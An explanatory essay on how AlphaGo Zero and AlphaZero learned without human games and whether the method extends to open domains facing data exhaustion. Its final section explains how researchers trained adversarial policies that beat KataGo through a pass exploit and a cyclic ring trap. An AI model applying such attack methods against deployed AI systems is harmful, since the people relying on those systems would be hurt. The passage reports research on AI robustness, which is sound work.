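# AlphaZero's superhuman play without human data, and whether the method transfers to open domains

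## The precedent and the data objection

AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its developers had first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, and only then had it practise against itself. In 2017 DeepMind presented a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started from random moves and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A more general program, AlphaZero, then taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone.

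This is odd on its face. People have played Go for thousands of years, and one would expect a learner to do better with their games than without them. (DeepMind had also improved the program's neural network and its search in the meantime, so the 100–0 score is no clean measure of what the human games had cost. But leaving them out plainly did not hold the new program back.)

AlphaZero's success without human data matters beyond Go because the language models behind today's chatbots learn mostly from human-written text, which is in limited supply. Whether AI can keep improving once that text runs out depends partly on whether AlphaZero's method also works in open domains.

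### Learning by trial in a small game

AlphaGo and its successors use reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward that measures how things turned out, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

In a game small enough to follow by hand, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A system learning this game needs a rule for choosing its moves, called a policy. Here the policy is a table that gives, for each heap size, the probability of taking one counter and the probability of taking two. At the start, every entry is fifty-fifty. The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1, which makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The system also needs a simulator, a program that computes the result of each action. For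 this game, the simulator only has to subtract the counters taken from the heap. Finally, the system needs an opponent. In self-play, it produces its own experience by playing against current or past versions of itself.

After each game the system makes the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. It learns the end of the game first. With two counters left, taking both wins at once and taking one loses, so the policy soon takes both nearly every time. A player who faces three can take one or two, but either way the opponent can now finish, so the system's value estimate for a heap of three (its prediction of the final result from that position) falls towards −1. A heap of four then becomes a good one to face, since taking one leaves the opponent with three. Five is good for the same reason, six is bad, and with seven the right move is to take one. The system ends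 up leaving its opponent a multiple of three whenever it can, without being told to and without ever seeing a person play.

Go has too many positions to store in a table, so the program uses a neural network instead. The network is a very large adjustable formula that gives move probabilities and value estimates, even for positions that were not in its training. The program also looks ahead through possible continuations before it moves, which is called tree search. The other elements are the same as in the counter game.

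### What AlphaGo took from people

The original AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, this network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier work by other groups. A copy of the network then played against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy beat the purely imitative network in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best earlier network trained only to imitate people had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

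The team also ran into a small data shortage when training a network to predict the winner from a position. They first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so a large collection of games contained far fewer independent examples than it seemed to. The team then had the program play millions of new games against itself and took one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

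The finished program still relied on human games. The network trained to imitate human players guided the tree search better than the stronger network that had gone through self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on the single best one. In 2016, one could reasonably have concluded that Go programs needed both human games and self-play.

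### When the text runs out

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. For years, base models improved as developers trained them on more text with more computing power. The objection to expecting this to continue is that the stock of human text is finite. Once developers have used most of the useful text (data exhaustion), progress should slow. AI systems that had taken over the work of improving AI would face the same shortage, so self-improvement might stall too.

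The forecast date for running out of language data has already moved back once. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (November 2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, working with the AI trends research group Epoch AI, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. Their June 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues), estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a piece of text, on average about four fifths of an English word.) It projected with 80% confidence that models would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032.

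The estimated stock of text grew between the two forecasts because of new findings about training, not because anyone had discovered more text. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers do, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. They had also found that a model can go through the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The size of the stock therefore depends partly on technique, and the date it runs out also depends on commercial choices. A company that wants a model to be cheap to run will make it smaller and train it on more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that if developers took this policy to an extreme, the text would run out by 2025.

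Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the earlier estimate of 2026 to 2032, which is still the newest published figure. It adds that leading researchers have publicly said the good text has already run out, a state called "peak data". New writing is also becoming a less reliable source of additional text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 about one in four pages open to web crawlers contained text that AI had generated or edited.

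Exhaustion here means that the supply of text stops growing, though models can still learn from what exists. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training ever larger models on a fixed stock of text could still bring gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off. Beyond that point, they looked to synthetic data (generated by AI systems), images and other non-text data, and better sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. They expected these efforts to succeed because so much money would go into the problem. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise calls the difficulty surmountable.

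Synthetic data has a mixed record so far. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining, and cites research in which models deteriorated when synthetic text replaced human text. (Keeping some human text in the mix can prevent this.) Synthetic data does help in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Given these findings, AlphaGo Zero's success is surprising, because it trained only on synthetic data and did not deteriorate. One difference is that the rules of Go determine the winner of every game it generates, so the recorded result is correct even when both sides play badly, whereas nothing guarantees that a web page written by a language model is correct.

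### Two readings of the precedent

Some people took AlphaGo Zero to show that human data is dispensable, and perhaps a handicap. Scientific American quoted a DeepMind blog post that said the new technique "is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted a commentary by the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. Silver and colleagues had suggested that expert data may limit the performance of systems trained on it. If that is true in general, running out of human text is no great loss, because more of it would not have taken systems past human ability.

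DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) argues for a broad version of this view in *From games to biology and beyond*, which traces a line from AlphaGo to systems that prove mathematical statements, discover algorithms and predict protein shapes.

Others answer that Go was a special case because it has an exact simulator, a fixed list of legal moves and a result that nobody can dispute. Open domains, such as scientific research, business strategy and essay-writing, have none of these. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives this view some support. In it, Silver and colleagues describe their approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", games in which both players see everything, though they add that similar algorithms have worked in robotics and industrial control. The sceptics in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argue that today's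 models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate realistic practice for themselves, and that they won't gain that understanding without such practice.

The Go result does not decide between the two. It shows that a machine can surpass human experts without learning from them. But Go had all of its convenient features at once, so the result can't show which of them the method depended on. Hassabis's list of successors doesn't settle the matter either. The protein system, AlphaFold 2, learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and the mathematical one, AlphaProof, combines AlphaZero's methods with language models trained on human text.

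### What "without human data" leaves in

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "without human data." People can contribute to a learning system in at least four ways, and a claim to have done without human help usually covers only one or two of them.

People can supply demonstrations of the behaviour a system should imitate, as players on a Go server did for AlphaGo. They can also supply tasks. Go needs only one task, because two players starting from an empty board will keep producing new positions for as long as the program runs. A language model that practises mathematics or programming needs a steady supply of problems, and good ones are hard to write. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck in making them.

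People also design the reward, even in Go, where it seems to come with the game. The customary ways of counting the score are not well defined when play stops before the two sides have settled their boundaries, as often happens when a beginner plays at random. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind therefore trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a machine can apply to any position. In mathematics and programming, a program that reliably checks whether an answer is right, such as a set of tests for code, can often provide the reward, but for an essay somebody has to decide what counts as good.

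The last contribution is the text used in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero had none, so in its case "without human data" means no demonstrations and no text, although people still chose the game and wrote the rules and scoring into the program. For a language model, the same phrase may mean only that it was given no worked solutions to the problems it practised on. Its pretraining text still includes a good part of the internet, with worked solutions among it. The same is true of a model that also invents its own problems.

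The data objection is mainly about this last contribution. If a language model improves by practice after pretraining, that may show it can improve without *more* human text, which is all the optimistic reading requires. It doesn't show that the model could have managed without any human text.

### What computing cannot supply

Self-play could stand in for human games because, as Silver and colleagues note at the start of their 2016 paper, the rules of any game of perfect information fix the outcome of every position under perfect play. A child can work out these outcomes in the counter game. In Go, the number of possible move sequences has about 360 digits, so no computer will ever list them all, and a program has to learn to estimate outcomes that the rules have already fixed. With more computing, the program can play more games, and each game gives it new evidence about those outcomes.

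Now suppose that one of the seven counters has a red dot underneath, and whoever picks up that counter loses. Running a billion games in a simulator that models only subtraction would not reveal which counter has the dot, so someone has to turn the counters over to find it.

No rulebook contains a drug's effect on patients, so a system that practised only against itself would just become more expert in its own assumptions, however long it practised. The data it needs can also take a long time to collect. *Transformer* gives the example of an AI that might need 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and reports that people on both sides of the argument mostly accept delays of this kind.

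The boundary is less sharp than it looks in the example, because a machine can search recorded facts for conclusions that nobody has yet drawn, without a laboratory. Hassabis describes a DeepMind system that analysed decades of published work and arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. The hypothesis could be reached by reading and reasoning, but the researchers had needed experiments to find out whether it was true.

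Physics may determine what a drug does in a body, just as the rules of Go determine the value of a position. But nobody can calculate the drug's effects accurately from the equations of physics with a practical amount of computation, so doctors give the drug to people and observe what happens.

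## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

The system in the counter game learned from results alone, so it reinforced the winner's bad moves along with the good ones and relied on the errors averaging out. That works for a game of five or six moves, but a game of Go runs to a couple of hundred, and the winner usually makes plenty of mistakes. AlphaGo Zero uses its results mainly to learn to judge positions. It learns about moves from tree search, which compares the alternatives during the game.

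Training repeats one cycle. The program plays a complete game against itself, using a neural network that proposes moves and evaluates positions. Before every move, a tree search guided by the network finds better moves than the network proposed. The program then adjusts the network so that its proposals are closer to what the search found and its evaluations are closer to how the game ended. The next searches start from better proposals, so they find even better moves.

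### One network with two outputs

The network takes the board position, s, and computes a list of probabilities, p, and a value estimate, v. The list has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing, and it is the program's policy when it doesn't look ahead. The value estimate ranges from −1 (the player to move is sure to lose) to +1 (sure to win). The network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, are together written θ. They start out random, so p and v are useless at first.

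The original AlphaGo had separate networks for moves and for values, and it also judged positions by playing out quick, rough games from them. AlphaGo Zero dropped these games and judged positions by v alone.

### How the search chooses what to explore

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates this new position once. The program adds it to the tree and passes its v back along the path, so that every move on the way gets an updated average. (Go is zero-sum, so the sign of v flips at each step back.)

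For each move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. P is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move at first glance. N is the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far, and Q is the average value of the positions they reached. Wherever the path branches, the simulation takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + k × P × √(visits to all the moves at this branch) / (1 + N)

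Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for exploring, which is large for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried. The constant k sets the bonus's weight.

Suppose there are three candidate moves, k is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so the square root is 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
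| A | 0.60 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | **0.39** |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.25 |

The next simulation goes through B, even though the network assigned A twice the probability. Suppose it reaches a position that looks bad for the player, with a value of −0.30. B now has five visits, and its average drops from 0.15 to 0.06. With 17 visits in total, the scores become 0.31 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.26 for C, so the following simulation goes through A. C's bonus grows each time a simulation goes through another move, so the search will eventually try C again.

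When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If moves A, B and C received 400, 1,120 and 80 visits, π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, compared with the network's original 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Visit counts are more reliable than average values here, because a move can have a high average after two lucky visits but gets a thousand visits only if its average stays high.

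For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program then picks its move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search, so that the search can still try moves to which the network gives a low probability.

### What training minimises

At the end of the game, the program counts the score. The result, z, is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for every position in which the loser was. Each position in the game thus becomes a training example with two answers attached: the search probabilities π and the result z. Training adjusts θ, a little at a time, to make this quantity (the loss) smaller:

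(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², is the squared error in the value estimate. If the network gives a position 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. If the player wins, it is 0.64. Over many games, minimising this term pushes v towards the average result of similar positions.

The expression −πᵀ log p measures how badly the network's suggestions match the search. It is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. For the three moves above, using natural logarithms, it comes to 1.09. Its minimum is 0.75, which it reaches only when p equals π.

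The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a constant c = 0.0001. It penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The result of the game appears only in the value term, so the loss function does not directly make a move less probable because the player who made it lost. Wins and losses affect the policy indirectly. They correct v, better values improve the search, and the improved search gives p a better target.

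DeepMind also tested the network every 1,000 training steps to check that it had improved. The new version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best version generated the training games in batches of 25,000.

### Why every move gets a better target

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026 and explained the method in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. In his hypothetical example, two equally good versions of a program play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one version wins 51 because it happened to play one better move in a single game. A learner that imitates the winner's moves has one useful example among some 30,000 moves it learns nothing from. It can still improve by playing millions of games, but it wastes most of the computation.

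Tree search produces a corrected training target for every position, whether the player went on to win or lose. This target, π, also contains more information than a single best move, because it covers all the moves, including how close the second-best one came. According to the flashcards accompanying the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, one version of Jang's rebuilt program chose its moves by search but, instead of using these targets, trained its policy only on the moves from games it had won. It stalled at winning about half its games against KataGo, a strong open-source program.

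But why should π be better than p at all, when the search gets its values from the same network? The reason is that p is a guess made at a glance, while the search tests the guess against positions several moves further on. By then more of the game has been decided, and v is easier to get right. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) puts this more exactly. It shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to an optimisation problem, which *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes out. In simplified notation, the ideal search probabilities π̄ are the ones that maximise

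Σ π̄(a) Q(a) − (k / √n) × KL(p ‖ π̄)

The sum is the average value of the moves if the program chooses them with probabilities π̄. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π̄ is from the network's original probabilities p, and n is the number of simulations. The penalty for moving away from p shrinks as n grows, so π̄ stays close to p after a few simulations and concentrates on the moves with the highest Q after many.

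According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy as long as the value estimates, Q, are accurate enough. Jang calls the improvement a heuristic that works in practice but can fail. If a program always resigns lost games, its training data may stop including finished positions. It then loses the ability to evaluate them, and the search carries the errors back up the tree until π is worse than p. Jang's remedy is to play about a tenth of the games to the end. AlphaGo Zero also did this, but Silver and colleagues' stated reason was to check how often the program resigned games it could have won.

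At the start of training the parameters are random, so v is worthless and searching with it achieves little. According to Jang, the network learns positions near the end of the game first because they are easy to judge. Search then carries those values back to earlier positions, much as the counter-game system worked back from a heap of two. Jang reports that about 50,000 games of purely random play on a small 9×9 board are enough to learn a fairly good value function. The network learns to judge the middle of the game last, because openings are close to even and endings are close to settled.

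### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, under the same time limits as the games in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

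DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games, and held a tournament in which programs had five seconds per move. It rated them on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of the time.

| Program | Elo rating | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes |
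| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No |

AlphaGo Fan had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. The last row shows that the trained network came close to AlphaGo Fan's level when it played its first choice of move without search. Adding search during play raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

The better network alone could explain the 100–0 score, even if the human games had done no harm. Silver and colleagues separately compared several network designs by training them on the same fixed set of self-play games. Using a residual network, a newer design, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. A combined gain of about 1,200 points corresponds to about 999 expected wins in 1,000 games.

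AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for judging how much the human games helped. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and kind of search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, about what a lead of 327 Elo points predicts. Even this match didn't isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used handcrafted features of the position and the quick, rough playouts that AlphaGo Zero had abandoned. It does show that self-play could overcome any advantage Master got from starting with human games.

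AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human Go players know. Three hours into the first run, it was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and it went on to find corner sequences that professionals use, along with new variations that it eventually played more often. It learned about ladders, running captures that can cross the whole board, only much later in training, although human beginners learn them early.

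### The same network trained on human games

The DeepMind team also ran a more direct test. They trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

After three days of training, the self-taught network predicted the professionals' moves correctly 49.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the human-trained network. Yet the self-taught program played better, starting far behind but beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. It also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse about predicting winners, but the table of errors clearly shows that the self-taught network did better.) Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo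 Zero may have been learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

The program matched half the professionals' moves, which is a lot for a program that had never been shown one. Presumably many positions have a move that any strong player would find. Where the program and the professionals differ, imitation has a drawback, because a network that copies the professionals perfectly also copies their mistakes, and the loss counts a better move as an error.

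The experiment compares self-play with imitation alone, which is a narrower question than whether human games are useful. The human-trained network learned from amateur games on KGS and did not then train through self-play. Comparing self-play with and without initial training on human games would be more relevant to concerns about data exhaustion. AlphaGo Master comes closest to providing that comparison, with the complications already mentioned.

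### Chess and shogi

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) presented AlphaZero, which kept AlphaGo Zero's loop but removed several features that suited only Go. Chess games can be drawn, so v predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, because pawns move only forwards and chess therefore lacks this symmetry. The team also dropped the 400-game test for new networks and always generated games with the latest network.

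AlphaZero trained for 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. 5,000 TPUs generated games while another 16 trained the network. The chess program overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours.

In the match that followed, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost 6. The other 839 were draws, so by the usual scoring it took about 57% of the points. That is a clear win but not a rout, and strong chess programs draw so often that a rout is hard to achieve. In shogi, where draws are rarer, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go it won 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. (Both Go programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero's steps used twice as many positions each.)

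Stockfish and AlphaZero need different hardware, so no match between them could be perfectly even. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores plus four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish, a version with a library of prepared openings, and the original when AlphaZero had only a tenth of the thinking time. In chess, it searched about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Stockfish's rate, but made up for this by choosing much better positions to search.

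Stockfish's way of judging positions came from decades of work by programmers and strong players. Such work doesn't carry over from one game to another, which is why AlphaZero impressed people even though computers had been beating chess champions since 1997. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a single approach can be both general and strong.

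AlphaZero's training method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters every time. The shogi network could not use anything the chess network had learned, whereas a person who knows chess picks up shogi faster.

### What people still supplied

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge of Go that went into the program. Besides including the rules and the scoring, the designers chose how to present the board to the network, as a 19×19 grid with 17 layers. Eight layers mark the current player's stones now and at the seven previous steps, eight do the same for the opponent, and one shows whose turn it is. The history is necessary because the rules forbid some repetitions, so the current stones alone don't determine which moves are legal. The network was of a type developed for recognising images, which looks for the same local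 patterns everywhere on a grid. This suits Go very well and chess less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move, but AlphaZero successfully used the same design for all three games.

People also had to find settings that worked, such as the exploration constant in the search. For AlphaGo Zero, the team tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. AlphaZero reused these settings for every game, except for the amount of random noise and the schedule for how fast the network learns, so the settings evidently didn't depend much on the game.

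AlphaGo Zero started without any advice about strategy. Every earlier Go program had a rule against filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because doing so is nearly always a terrible move. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid the move by losing games.

### What it cost, and what it costs now

DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero doesn't give the number of chips that generated the games. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* estimates it by multiplying 5 million games by 250 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, which comes to 500 million seconds, or about 6,000 days of computing. The run lasted three days, so about 2,000 TPUs must have been working in parallel. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, confirmed the figure. AlphaZero's Go run was larger, using 5,000 TPUs for 13 days, or about 1.5 million chip-hours.

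AlphaGo Zero used far more computing than any other AI system of its time. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel puts the total at 3 × 10²³ operations and calls it a huge outlier from the trend. Learning without human data was expensive, and it was possible because DeepMind could buy more computing.

Training such a program has since become much cheaper. According to Jang, KataGo, an open-source program released by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, cut the computing needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of about 40. For the 2026 rebuild, the company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000, of which Jang spent roughly $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final training run. Jang used AI coding tools for much of the programming.

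These figures are not directly comparable with DeepMind's, because Jang's rebuilt program reached its strength by training against KataGo, an opponent that was already very good. When the interview was recorded, Jang was still checking whether the program could learn from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero had. On *AutoGo*, the page that hosts the code, Jang writes that the best model "plays OK" but has trouble telling living groups of stones from dead ones, and blames the machine-friendly scoring rules it trained on.

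Still, Jang's training did not rely on human games even indirectly, since KataGo had itself learned from scratch. Jang needed less computing because KataGo had already done the exploring. As Jang says on the podcast, being the first to do something always takes much more computing than catching up. That matters for any forecast that extends AlphaZero's method to open domains, where there is no KataGo to train against and the first system to succeed would need the full amount of computing.

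### What each step relies on

The loop works because board games have some convenient properties. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed those of Go in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo, in context*, and several correspond directly to steps in the loop.

The search needs exact next states. When a simulation follows a line of play twenty moves deep, the program has to know precisely which position it arrives at. With a slightly inaccurate simulator, the errors would build up along the line, and the averages would describe positions that can't occur. (MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of the game instead of being given one.)

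The search also has to be able to restart from the same position. All 1,600 simulations begin there, which makes the comparison between moves fair. Someone negotiating a contract can test only one opening offer this way, because the other side will have heard it before any second offer is made.

Training the value estimate, v, requires a definite final score, z. Without z, nothing would correct v, and because the search depends on v, the policy's training targets would soon go wrong too. A single score at the end of 200 moves is enough, but it must be correct.

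The method also needs a manageable number of possible moves. Go has 362, few enough that the network can give each one a probability and the search can return to the good ones hundreds of times. The exploration formula depends on those repeat visits. Jang points out that a language model will almost never produce the same continuation twice, so nearly every visit count would be zero or one, which would give the formula no useful information. This is one reason tree search has been hard to apply to language models, though Jang doesn't rule out that some version will work.

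Trials also have to be fast. The three-day run involved about two trillion simulations, at 250 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move. If each had been a one-second laboratory test, running them one after another would have taken about 62,000 years.

Finally, self-play always gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of its own strength, so both sides won often enough for the results to be informative. If it had started by playing AlphaGo Lee, it would have lost every game, and v would have learned only to predict defeat. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as learning from the strongest player in the world, namely itself. Self-play can leave weaknesses that neither side knows how to exploit, but it provides a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty. A cancer researcher has no such supply, because the disease is as hard on the first day as it will ever be,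 and a beginner who fails a thousand times may learn very little about which attempts came closest.

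## What self-play guarantees, and how KataGo was beaten

Self-play gives a program a well-matched opponent, but learning to beat itself doesn't necessarily make the program better at beating others. Two-player zero-sum games at least have a definite target, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo, which also learned by self-play, plays Go far better than any human, but it turned out to be surprisingly far from that target.

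### A strategy no opponent can exploit

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A player who has to announce each throw in advance will lose every game. But if the player announces only that they will choose rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each, the opponent can't use that information. Whatever the opponent does, the player wins a third of the games, loses a third and ties a third, for an average score of 0.

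John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both sides have a strategy like this in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Write u(p, q) for the first player's average reward when the players use strategies p and q. Then

max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q) = V

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference, as long as the players may randomise. V, the value of the game, is 0 in rock-paper-scissors and +1 for whoever moves first in the counter game with seven counters, because that player can always win by leaving a multiple of three each turn.

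A program that finds its minimax strategy will average at least V against any opponent, so it doesn't need to learn from human games. (The theorem doesn't extend to games with more than two players.) A strategy's exploitability is how far below V it would average against the opponent best suited to beating it. In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

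### Why beating the last version is not enough

Suppose version 1 of a program always throws rock. Version 2 learns to beat it by always throwing paper, version 3 learns to throw scissors, and version 4 is back to rock. Each version beats the one before in every game, but the exploitability never falls. Each new version would have passed DeepMind's test for new AlphaGo Zero networks, which only required beating the best network so far. AlphaGo Zero wasn't cycling like this, since it also beat separately trained programs. The site that coordinates KataGo's training rates its networks in games against a variety of others to guard against this problem.

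One remedy is to play the best response to the average of all past throws, not just to the latest version. Starting from a single rock, and repeating the previous throw if two are equally good, the program's record develops like this:

| Throws so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
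| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% | 0.08 |
| 9,964 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.01 |

The program's throws still cycle, in longer and longer runs, but the overall frequency of each throw approaches one third. George Brown proposed this procedure, called fictitious play, in 1951. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies converge to optimal play in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

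AlphaZero plays with its latest network rather than such an average, so Robinson's proof doesn't cover it. There was still some reason to expect cycling to fade in Go as programs improved. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that as players of real games become more skilled, they increasingly fall into a simple ranking, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

### Training an attacker

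Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, because the game has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. But researchers can find a lower bound by training an opponent that beats the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

The researchers froze KataGo's strongest network so that it could no longer learn, then trained an attacker against it from random parameters. They used a method close to AlphaZero's, with two changes. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. The attacker could run this network on any position but had no access to its parameters. An untrained attacker would have lost every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo.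 They moved on to stronger versions as it improved, and then gave KataGo more time to search.

The first attacker exploited Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a player no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass while behind on this count, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 new games.

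The second attacker's wins are harder to dismiss as a technicality. Trained against the patched program, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker used 600 simulations per move, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

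### The trap

A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround some of its stones, which then look dead, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The researchers' site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one game in which this begins at move 74 and takes more than 100 moves. Throughout most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often it detects the danger only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

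David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation on a Go forum, posting as lightvector in the thread *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may have learned something like a walk along the stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the walk counts the same liberties several times and makes a nearly dead group look very safe. Wu estimates that this faulty rule works on more than 99.9% of positions from ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

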